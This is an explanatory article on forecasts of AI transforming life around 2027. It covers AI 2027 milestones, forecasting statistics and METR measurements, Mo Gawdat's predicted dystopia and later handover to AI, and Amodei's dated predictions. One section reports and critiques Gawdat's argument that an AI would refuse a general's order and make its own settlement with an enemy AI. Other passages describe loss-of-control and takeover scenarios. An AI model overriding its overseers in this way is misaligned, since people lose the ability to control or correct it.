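# Forecasts that AI will reshape daily life by about 2027, and timelines for handing decisions over to AI

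## What the forecasts predict and how to read them

Since 2024, a number of AI researchers, company heads and commentators have predicted that AI will begin to change work and daily life sharply around 2027. Some of them also predict that AI systems will later take over major decisions from people, usually ten to fifteen years off. The forecasts are easy to misread because people use the same year for quite different events.

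The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his group, the AI Futures Project, has revised its dates several times since publication. The scenario opens with a prediction that the impact of superhuman AI "over the next decade" will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. The year in the title refers to a narrower claim about when AI systems might be able to do certain kinds of work.

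### The events that a date can refer to

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones unusually precisely. The one it expects soonest is the Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition is about what the company would prefer if it had to choose, so the milestone can be reached without any engineer losing a job.

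AI research requires programming, but it also requires research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right lessons from them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Forecasters watch for this point because AI systems could then develop better AI systems without human help, and those could develop better ones again, a loop called recursive self-improvement. Its speed is very uncertain. In the simulations behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the step from automated research to superintelligence sometimes took months, and sometimes progress stalled until more computing power became available.

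A further milestone in the AI Futures Project's forecasts is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For its model, the group defines this as a system that could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system doesn't have to be able to do all those jobs at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them on half of the country's AI computing power. So when the milestone arrives, there may be far too few chips to do all the work the system is capable of. The definition also leaves out physical jobs.

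All of these milestones concern what AI can do. Wide use also depends on what firms, schools, public bodies and households choose to buy and adopt. Even then, work and home life may not visibly change. Millions of people may use a system to draft emails while their jobs, incomes and family routines stay much the same. A handover, in which people give up the final say over major decisions, would be as much a political and legal event as a technical one.

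Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, drew up a similar list in November 2026, with some darker entries. He distinguishes six events: the arrival of a capability, its impact on the physical world, humans dropping out of AI research, a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, and human extinction. Two people who both say "2027" may be thinking of different events on that list that are years apart.

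### AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled people at most or all mental work. Definitions vary, and forecast dates depend heavily on which one is used. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task was 2047. The median date for all human occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116, 69 years later, even though the two descriptions sound similar. The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term AGI in its own work, except as a loose label for several milestones.

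The AI company Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's definition, which requires intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, a higher bar than matching skilled people. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI, doubts that the term AGI is still much use. He told The Guardian, as Antena 3 reported in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, that it made sense when AI systems could only play chess or Go, but means less now that they are already fairly general.

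Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term describes effects, so no test score can establish that a system is transformative, though journalists sometimes use it as another word for AGI. A system that matches experts on every examination but that few organisations put to serious use might change society less than a weaker system that many organisations reorganise their work around.

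Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all mental work. The AI Futures Project defines "much better" as a lead over the best people that is twice their lead over the median professional.

### Delegation and handover

Delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that people can still overrule or take back. Handover means giving AI systems such full authority over major decisions that people can no longer overrule them, or have agreed not to. If a hospital lets software schedule its operations and a manager can change the schedule, the hospital has delegated, even if the manager rarely steps in. If a parliament gave an AI system control of the national budget and bound itself never to reverse the system's decisions, that would be a handover.

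The boundary between delegating decisions to AI and handing over control is less clear in practice. An organisation can keep the right to overrule a system but lose the ability to, for instance after the staff who understood the work have left. Extensive delegation over a long time could therefore lead to something close to a handover that nobody decided on. But the amount of delegation alone is a poor guide to how much control people have lost, because they keep more control when they delegate many small, reversible decisions than a single large, irreversible one.

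People may also lose control without deciding to hand it over. Mowshowitz's point of no return could pass this way, and he expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course. Even specialists use these terms loosely. When Lifland wrote in November 2026 that he feared humanity might soon no longer be in control of its future, others in the field asked what he meant. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon remarked, in an exchange that thezvi reproduces, that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction and others use them for a milder, gradual loss of influence. Readers need a definition of "loss of control" before they can compare a forecast of it with a forecast of a handover.

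### The most likely year and the median year

A forecaster who is honest about uncertainty spreads probability over many years. There are at least two ways to reduce such a forecast to a single date. The modal year is the most likely one, and the median year is the one by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The invented figures below show how far apart the two can be.

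| Period | Chance that the milestone arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 9% | 49% |
| 2030 | 7% | 56% |
| Later or never | 44% | |

If the remaining 44% is spread thinly over many later years, the mode is 2027, since no other year has as much as 20%. The median is 2030, because the running total first passes 50% that year. This forecaster could truthfully say both "2027 is the most likely year" and "it will probably not happen by the end of 2027", since the chance of arrival by then is 25%. The median is later than the mode because the distribution has a long tail, as the milestone cannot arrive much earlier than now but could arrive decades later.

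The year in the title of AI 2027 was the mode, and the medians of Kokotajlo and his colleagues were somewhat later. Several newspapers then compared the old mode with a newer median and so overstated how much the group's forecasts had changed, as the AI Futures Project points out in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). A forecaster who runs a computer model once, with every input set to its median value, can also get a date significantly different from the median of many runs with varied inputs.

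Detailed scenarios also need careful reading. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote theirs one period at a time, each following from the last. If a scenario has ten such steps, and each independently has a 90% chance of happening on schedule, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%. A scenario without delays can therefore be faster than what will probably happen, even if each step is more likely than not to happen on time.

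### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Many of these forecasts are conditional. In *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) assumed no large-scale catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or AI companies, and no significant supply chain disruption. Lifland and colleagues also assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in their November 2026 update.

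A conditional probability is the chance of an event if some condition holds. To get the overall chance, a reader also has to estimate how likely the condition is and how likely the event is without it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by some date if nobody slows AI development and a 10% chance if somebody does, and that there is a 60% chance nobody will. The overall chance is 0.6 × 50% plus 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. Someone who quotes the 50% as a plain prediction assumes that no government or company will slow AI development.

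The condition also affects how to score the forecast later. If companies stop training new models for a year and the milestone fails to arrive, we learn little about whether the forecasters judged the technology correctly. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues call for a pause, or at least a substantial slowing, of frontier AI development, and if enough people took their advice, the date could not be tested.

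### From capability to changed lives

Predicting when AI will be capable of something is different from predicting when it will change society. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that AI can do most desk work by a certain date, and that if it can, there is a 20% chance that such systems are in wide use by then. The chance that AI has changed people's lives in this way by that date is then 50% × 20%, or 10%. A reader who became certain of the capability would raise that chance only to 20%, unless something also sped up adoption.

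The result depends heavily on the date. For a deadline five years later, the same imaginary forecaster might give 80% for the capability and 60% for wide use if the capability exists, for a combined probability of 48%. The calculation also does not cover every route to change, because weaker systems that people already have may alter work before the stronger ones exist.

There are good reasons to expect society to change more slowly than AI does. Malcolm Murray, one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian that enormous inertia in the real world will delay complete societal change, according to Antena 3. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) goes further, claiming that even if all AI progress stopped immediately, the effects of systems already in use would take more than a decade to work through institutions and labour markets. That figure is a commentator's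 judgement and isn't based on a measurement, but organisations can still be absorbing one generation of a technology when the next arrives.

Those who expect rapid change answer that the past may be a poor guide, because sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work of adoption itself. Capability dates also matter even if adoption is slow, because what happens inside a few AI companies does not depend on adoption elsewhere. If Mowshowitz is right about the dangers, a point of no return could come before most households noticed much difference. Adoption figures are therefore much more relevant to forecasts of changed daily life than to forecasts of lost control.

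### What can test a forecast early

If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in a particular year and it doesn't happen, that is only weak evidence against the forecast. Evidence that arrives sooner is useful, and two measures come up often.

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research group in Berkeley, estimates it by timing human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve to the AI system's success on tasks of different lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the system can work alone.

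A capabilities index combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, draws on 41 benchmarks and gives more credit for success on the harder ones. The method comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams.

Both measures can show whether capability is growing as fast as a forecaster expected. The original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. A stall would weaken any forecast that relies on this trend. But turning the trend into a date requires further assumptions. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) warned that changing a single assumption about how the growth will accelerate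 can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050 in the AI Futures Project's model.

The measurements are also becoming harder to make. METR marks values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. He adds that most benchmarks use well-defined tasks with easily checked answers, whereas in real workplaces goals shift and colleagues may disagree about whether a job was done well. METR also found the horizon 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software. Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating, so a 50% horizon of several hours does not mean that a firm can safely delegate every task of that length.

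An overall index can hide differences between skills. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167, against 164 for GPT-6 Astra. The software engineering score is more relevant to a forecast about automated coding.

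Even a clear benchmark result may not settle a disagreement about timelines. Epoch AI compared people's benchmark forecasts with their longer-range expectations and found that those who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect faster benchmark gains. But it notes that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, so a high score that both expected would give neither a reason to change his mind.

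Evidence from actual work is more telling. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo most wanted reliable data over time on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. People tend to overestimate their own speed-up, according to the AI Futures Project post where he wrote this. He also named revenue as a test. He would take growth of fourfold or more in AI companies' revenue in 2026 as a sign of shorter timelines, and a doubling or less as a sign of longer ones. Revenue shows that customers are paying, but a firm can pay for a tool well before it changes how its staff work.

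Checking forecasts that AI will change daily life requires other data: surveys of how often people use AI and what they use it for, and statistics on employment, wages, productivity and working hours. The evidence for a handover of decisions is in laws, contracts and company rules, and in whether anyone can still reverse an AI system's decision when they try.

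## Mo Gawdat's forecast of disruption from 2027 and a later handover

Mo Gawdat is a former chief business officer of Google X, Alphabet's division for long-shot experimental projects. He left Google in 2018 and now writes and speaks about AI and happiness. In August 2025 he told Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast The Diary of a CEO, that the world would enter a bad period in 2027. He expected it to last 12 to 15 years and to end when people hand control to AI. Few forecasters link the disruption to a handover so directly, and even fewer have as large an audience. An episode with Gawdat in June 2026 drew about 4.5 million views on YouTube, according to Summify's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026).

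### The dates

In an August 2025 interview (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025), Gawdat says that signs of trouble had appeared in 2024, would escalate in 2026 and would lead to a "clear slip" in 2027. He calls the period a dystopia, meaning adverse circumstances that may escalate beyond anyone's control. He expects powerful people to use AI against others in these years, rather than AI itself to turn on people, because he thinks every technology magnifies the abilities and values that people already have.

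The start of the 12 to 15 years is unclear. Gawdat at one point calls them "the next 12 to 15 years" and says they have already started, which would put the end between 2037 and 2040. Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* counts from 2027, which gives 2039 to 2042. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, Gawdat first told the interviewer Geoff Nielson that the handover was 12 to 15 years away, then about twelve minutes later said 5 to 7 years, "maybe 12 years at most". Counted from 2025, the second answer means 2030 to 2037.

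His predicted dates for advanced AI have moved earlier. In his 2021 book *Scary Smart*, he predicted that machines might overtake human intelligence as soon as 2029, according to Shortform's summary. He told Bartlett that in 2023 he had expected AGI in 2027, and that he now expected it in 2026 at the latest. Later in the interview he said that his own AGI had already happened, because AI could do everything he could, and do it better.

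Gawdat used to think people could still change course, but he now thinks a short dystopia is unavoidable in the near term. In an earlier webcast about *Scary Smart*, described by Walker & Dunlop, he was already optimistic about people eventually handing over to machines smarter than themselves.

Gawdat hedges more than headlines tend to suggest. He told Bartlett that anyone who claims to predict the future is arrogant, and he told Nielson that "inevitable" is only his conviction. He thinks people can still affect the length and severity of the bad period.

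### The parts of life he expects to change

Gawdat sums up the affected parts of life in the acronym FACE RIPS. The table lists them with examples from the two interviews, though he does not always say which heading an example belongs under.

| Part of life | What he expects |
|---|---|
| Freedom | More surveillance and forced compliance |
| Accountability | Politicians and AI developers whom nobody can call to account |
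| Human connection and equality | AI as a substitute for love and company; differences in intelligence between people cease to matter |
| Economics | Mass job losses, a trillionaire before 2030, and wide dependence on a basic income from the state |
| Reality | More manipulation, and people who accept a chatbot's single answer as the truth |
| Innovation and business | Tiny firms that do the work of hundreds of people; AI in place of many chief executives |
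| Power | Extreme concentration at the top, while cheap technology lets weak groups threaten strong ones |

Gawdat links changes in power to a loss of freedom. His example is the Houthi movement in Yemen, which uses drones that he prices at $3,000 against warships worth hundreds of millions. He argues that governments and companies that feel threatened in this way will tighten control, leaving everyone with less freedom. AI assistants could also reduce freedom, though more mildly. Someone who lets an assistant book all their travel may never notice that it chooses an airline because somebody earns a commission.

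The bleakest part of Gawdat's forecast is economic. If machines do the work, most people would live on a basic income funded by taxes on the machines' owners. Gawdat fears that owners who no longer need workers would see these people as a cost and pay them less and less.

### His claims about jobs

Gawdat's best-known line on employment, reported in Fortune by Burleigh (2025) in *AI is gutting workforces*, is that the idea of AI creating new jobs is "100% crap". His evidence comes mostly from his own experience. He says his startup, Emma Love, which helps people find lasting relationships, would once have needed 350 developers and now runs with a handful of people and many AI systems. But nobody has lost those jobs if a founder would never have hired 350 developers for such a project.

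He expects the best people in each occupation to keep their work for a while. Developers, graphic designers, online marketers and assistants would be hit early, with job losses of 10% to 50% in some sectors, though he gives no date. Manual workers would have longer, because he thinks robots need another four to five years to do physical work as well as AI now does mental work, and factories will then need a long time to build enough of them.

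Bartlett objected that when coal became cheaper, people found more uses for it and the coal industry grew. He also expected more work in human connection, such as his girlfriend's breathwork retreats. Gawdat agreed about the retreats but pointed out that her customers pay out of their salaries, so accountants who lose their jobs will stop booking. This is a better argument than his challenge to Bartlett to name a job that no machine can do, because people in earlier industrial revolutions couldn't name the coming jobs either. But it leaves out the people who gain from cheaper accounting, who will have more money to spend on something else. We can only tell which effect is larger from several years of employment figures.

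### The second dilemma, step by step

Gawdat's case for an eventual handover rests on two linked arguments, which he calls the first and second dilemmas. He set them out most fully for Nielson:

1. Companies and countries believe that they will lose their wealth or power if a rival leads in AI, so all of them race to develop it. This is the first dilemma.
2. Whoever makes an advance will use it. If one law firm adopts AI, other firms must do the same or become irrelevant.
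3. Armies face the same pressure. Once AI runs one side's war planning and missiles, human generals on the other side are too slow to respond, and they must hand over as well.
4. Human decisions drop out. This is the second dilemma, and Gawdat expects it to be humanity's salvation.
5. A general then orders his AI to kill a million people. It refuses, because it can settle the matter with the enemy's AI in a microsecond.

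Gawdat describes the first dilemma as a prisoner's dilemma, a game theory situation where each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither competed. The same reasoning can apply to delegation. The invented numbers below show how much one side gains from each choice.

| | Rival keeps human control | Rival delegates to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human control | 3 | 0 |
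| Delegate to AI | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is better in both columns, so both sides delegate and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each. In Gawdat's version, the leaders lose their power, as in the table, but he thinks everyone else is better off.

### Whether competition forces a full handover

The table includes only two choices, but real organisations have more. A firm can let AI do nearly all the work and keep a person who can stop it. Suppose the veto loses the firm 0.5 points by slowing it down but gains it 2 points by catching errors. The firm then does better than one without a veto, so competition favours delegation with a veto. If catching errors gains only 0.2 points, competition favours dropping the veto. The outcome therefore depends on how reliable the AI is and how much delays hurt the firm.

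How much a delay for human review matters varies widely between kinds of decision. Ten minutes of review may be fatal when a missile is ten minutes away, but it makes no difference to a national budget that takes months to prepare. Gawdat's general is a more convincing example than his law firm, which only has to use AI as a tool and can still have a partner sign every contract. Competition could remove people from some fast military decisions without removing them from government.

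Gawdat gives a real example of people ceasing to check software's decisions. He says that when he was at Google, staff added a server wherever the software specified one and never really wanted to object or verify. But they could have refused, so this was delegation. The example supports the claim that oversight can lapse through habit, which is weaker than the claim that rivals will force everyone to give it up.

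The last two steps of his argument are also in tension. If generals expect an AI to refuse orders and make peace with the enemy, they have a strong reason to keep control themselves or choose a more obedient AI. Competition would then favor systems that win for their owners. Gawdat partly recognizes this problem. He told Nielson he worries that capitalists will hear his warning and change tactics, but insisted that the handover is inevitable even if they do.

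Competition might also end before it forces a handover to AI. Gawdat accepts that a company that reached AGI far enough ahead of the others would probably dominate, and without rivals it would be under no pressure to hand over decisions. He thinks it more likely that several companies will get there within months of one another. Rivals could also make a treaty, as they did over nuclear weapons, or pool their research, as physicists do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Gawdat campaigns for a "CERN of AI", and if he succeeded, the race behind his second dilemma would stop.

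### Whether the AI would be benign

Gawdat's optimism about rule by AI starts from a fair comparison with the governments that exist, while people who fear it often compare it with good human government. He puts world military spending in 2024 at up to $2.71 trillion and says that less than 4% of it could end hunger and 10 to 12% could end extreme poverty. He says 10 to 12% could also fund free health care worldwide, which is hard to believe, since it comes to about $40 per person per year. He argues that people could already prevent a great deal of suffering but choose to spend the money on weapons. He adds that most people want to love and be loved and do not want to hurt anyone, so a ruler that reflected the majority would be kinder than most leaders today.

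One of his two main reasons for expecting AI to be such a ruler comes from physics. He argues that the universe tends towards disorder, that intelligence creates order, and that greater intelligence does so with less waste. War wastes lives and resources, so a superintelligent system would avoid it. He calls this the minimum energy principle. In thermodynamics, that name refers to a rule about how certain physical systems settle into equilibrium, which has no bearing on what an intelligent being wants. Efficiency also does not determine a system's goal. An efficient system built to conquer a country would try to conquer it with little waste. Gawdat would need to show that the orthogonality thesis, the philosophical idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, is false.

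Bartlett raised a related problem, that an AI devoted to efficiency might not want people to have children or use health services. Gawdat replied that nature creates abundance through more life, so tigers thrive when there are more deer. This example is much more reassuring about the survival of species than about individuals, because the tigers eat the weakest deer. He also accepted that such an AI would stop people flying back and forth between London and California, so even his good outcome includes rules that nobody could appeal against.

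His other reason is upbringing. He compares AI to the infant Superman, who becomes a hero because his adoptive parents teach him to protect people. The parents here are everyone whose words end up in training data. Pan Macmillan, his publisher, says *Scary Smart* shows how people can be good to the machines in the hope that the machines will be good to them. Training data does shape how AI systems behave, but AI companies choose the data and then train their systems further towards the behaviour they want, so the public is at best one influence among several. Nielson worried that those in power might be trying to enslave Superman. Gawdat agreed that most investment goes into what he calls killing, spying, gambling and selling, but he expects AI to outgrow such parents as a teenager does.

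Gawdat's argument again depends on his claim that intelligence leads to kindness. If that is true, human behaviour affects only how soon things improve; otherwise, a badly raised AI may stay bad. He offers little evidence beyond saying that the smartest people he knows want all species to survive when their egos don't control them. Excluding people controlled by their egos removes most of the likely counterexamples.

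His approach to regulation also fits poorly with a handover. He wants governments to regulate how people use AI and not how it is designed, much as the law punishes murder with a hammer but does not require hammers that cannot kill. But a hammer does not decide what to hit, and if AI makes decisions that nobody can overrule, its design matters more than how people use it.

### Where the 12 to 15 years come from

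Gawdat says he counts the period "exactly" as 12 to 15 years, but he doesn't show the calculation in either interview. When Bartlett asked him why, he said that lenders profit from war and that armies need to use up ageing weapons so they can buy new ones. Even if this were right, it wouldn't explain why the period starts in 2027 or how long it lasts, and it has little to do with AI.

Gawdat's other dates make his estimate of 12 to 15 years harder to explain. If AGI arrives by 2026 and AI then rapidly improves itself, as he expects, the technology could be ready for a handover well before 2037. The remaining years must come from the reluctance of people in power to give it up. That reluctance could last 5 years if a war forced them to hand over decisions, or 50 if keeping their vetoes had few drawbacks. Nobody has measured political reluctance over time the way METR has measured AI capability,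 so the estimate is best read as a guess.

### What 2027 can test

| Claim | His date | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2026 at the latest | Not by his standard, since he says it has already happened for him |
| A "clear slip" into dystopia | 2027 | No, because he sets no measure or threshold |
| AI lets people borrow 4,000 IQ points | About 2028 | No |
| Robots good enough to replace manual workers | About 2029 to 2030 | Yes, but not in 2027 |
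| A trillionaire made by AI investments | Before 2030 | Yes, from published estimates of wealth |
| Handover of major decisions | Between 2030 and 2042, depending on the interview and the starting year | Yes, if someone first specifies which decisions |

The IQ figure means very little. IQ tests rank people against other people, and 15 points usually correspond to one standard deviation. A gain of 4,000 points would be about 267 standard deviations, too many to correspond to a rank in any human population.

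The "clear slip" matters most because it is the part of the forecast that falls in 2027. Wars, layoffs and new surveillance laws happen in most years, so they would be weak evidence for it. For example, if such events had a 90% chance of occurring in 2027 if Gawdat is right and an 80% chance if he is wrong, seeing them should raise someone's confidence in him from 50% to only about 53%. A useful test would need a threshold set in advance, such as a stated fall in call-centre employment in a particular country, and a way to tell whether AI had caused it.

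His mechanism is easier to test than his dates. If the second dilemma is real, companies and armies that drop the human veto should start to outperform otherwise similar rivals that keep it. Researchers could look for that pattern in 2027, starting with fields where decisions are fast and results are easy to measure, such as financial trading and air defence.

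## The dates given by the heads of AI companies

Unlike Gawdat, who left the industry in 2018, the people who now run AI companies can see systems that nobody outside has used. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, matters most here because Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research knew of no other AI company with an official date for AGI in November 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have also named years. Most of these dates are for AI capabilities, and a few are for jobs and medicine.

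### Amodei's dates for powerful AI

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* took this as an admission that he had no clear timeline.

In March 2025 Anthropic published two versions of its forecast, one more confident than the other. In its submission to the White House's science and technology office, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its post announcing the submission, Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this to Amodei's essay, where he had written only that it could happen. The difference matters for scoring the forecast, because someone who thinks an event has a 20% chance can honestly write "could", but "expect"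 suggests more than 50%. The submission also includes a firmer claim with a later deadline, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

Amodei gave a third version the same month at a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners were two, three or maybe four years away, which means 2027 to 2029, and that he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident.

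In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further out. His earliest date had slipped from 2026 to 2027 in 15 months. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", which is a wide margin for a forecast only about two years ahead.

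Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added in November that AI was overtaking people in one domain after another. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, he wrote that AI models could not yet build their successors without people but could become capable of it "in the near future", which is too vague to score as a date.

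### Which parts of powerful AI exist

Anthropic's submission defines powerful AI by four properties:

- Nobel-level intellect in most disciplines
- use of every interface available to a person doing digital work, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet
- independent work on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks
- control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

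In his 2024 essay, Amodei also required enough computing power to run millions of copies of the AI, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

AI systems can browse the web and operate a mouse and keyboard, but Amodei's essay requires them to do so with more skill than the most capable people in the world. The essay sets no standard of skill for the fourth property, so a system that can send a command to a networked laboratory instrument has it in a weak sense.

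AI can already do some tasks independently that would take a person hours. In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks can reliably measure. Tasks that take weeks would be a large step further. Greenblatt also points out that Amodei's wording could mean either tasks that would take a person weeks or tasks that the AI itself works on for weeks.

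Nobel-level intellect is the hardest part of the definition to judge. The strongest evidence is in mathematics. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, cites an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow, as a sign of how fast the field is moving. But the definition requires this level in most disciplines, and Amodei also mentions writing extremely good novels in his essay, for which there is no agreed test.

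### Greenblatt's examination of the early-2027 prediction

Greenblatt tried to make the definition testable. He inferred that powerful AI should be able to do AI research with virtually no human help, nearly all the remote research work of any one company in most relevant scientific fields, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI systems obviously could do none of these things by the start of July 2027.

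He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, although he thought AI at least that capable was more likely than not within ten years. To see what Anthropic's date implied, he compressed the AI 2027 scenario to about 60% of its length and worked backwards from March 2027. On that path, AI would make Anthropic's research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September. It would take over nearly all research engineering by December and all AI research by February 2027.

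Greenblatt expected engineers to be about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026, mainly because METR's trend implied a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours by then. METR compares AI with good engineers, but full automation would require AI to beat the best engineers at the hardest tasks and handle projects that take people months. He also expected many minor skills that are hard to automate to delay the last stage of automation.

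Progress since then has been faster than Greenblatt expected. METR's estimates reached the 16-hour mark more than half a year earlier than he predicted. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Greenblatt had calculated that even a tenfold speed-up of engineers might make AI progress only about 70% faster. Unless the two figures measure different things, either engineers have sped up far more than he expected or their speed matters more to AI progress than he thought.

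But by Amodei's own account, AI had still not passed his main test, automating AI research, at the end of November. Anthropic has also postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January at the earliest, and Amodei hopes slower development across the industry will allow an extra year or two for safety work. If powerful AI has not arrived by July 2027, deliberate delay may be part of the reason.

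If powerful AI doesn't arrive by Anthropic's date, that would be some evidence against the company's forecast. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a chance of about 50%, while his own estimate was 6%. Someone who starts with 50% confidence in each estimate should lower their confidence in Anthropic's to about 35% if powerful AI doesn't arrive on time, and raise it to about 89% if it does.

### The share of code written by AI

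At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months" and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. Those periods ended in September 2025 and March 2026.

He did not say whose code he meant. He said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, choose its overall design, make it work with other code and judge whether it was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive until it could do these tasks too. He was therefore not predicting a 90% cut in programming jobs.

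People usually measure AI's share of code in lines, so the share depends on which lines they count. If a programmer and an AI system each write 1,000 lines of a product, the AI share is 50%. If the AI also writes 8,000 lines of test scripts that the programmer runs once and deletes, and the company counts those too, the share rises to 90%, though the product is the same. Some companies avoid this problem by counting only merged code, which is code the team has accepted into its shared codebase.

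The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how much faster engineers work. If an engineer spends a third of the working day writing code and AI reduces that time to nothing, AI writes 100% of the code but the engineer is only 1.5 times as fast. Greenblatt cites a 2025 estimate by Anthropic's staff that Claude, the company's AI model, made them 20% to 40% faster, when it probably wrote most of the code they committed.

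In April 2025, a month after Amodei's forecast, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that well over 30% of the company's new code involved engineers accepting AI suggestions. This is a looser measure than the share of code written by AI, and the figure was still far below 90%. In November 2025, Greenblatt concluded that the 90% forecast had not come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated.

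Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in January 2026 that, by Anthropic's figures, AI was doing 90% of the programming for the company's products, including its own AI. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The later figure may be lower because "programming" can include scripts that never enter the shared codebase. Also in June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies".

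If Amodei meant code in general, he missed both dates, since even at the major AI companies, AI was writing only "most" of the code by June 2026. If he meant Anthropic's code, his 90% prediction came true about four months late by the Axios figure, and possibly later by the company's count of merged code. He was still much closer than anyone who expected little change, because the share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose from almost nothing to a large majority in little more than a year. But all these figures come from companies that sell AI coding tools.

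### Jobs, medicine and cyberattacks

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that Amodei gave the same range in January 2026, which moves the deadline from May 2030 to January 2031. If Amodei keeps repeating the range, the deadline will keep moving, so it is fairer to judge the forecast by the first one.

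His medical forecasts have become bolder because their deadlines no longer depend on when powerful AI arrives. In 2024 he expected major advances in medicine within five to ten years of its arrival. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". Two months later, in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be relics of the past in "less than a decade", as reported in Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. The newer claims are in some tension with his 2024 warning, quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and cannot bypass physical limits.

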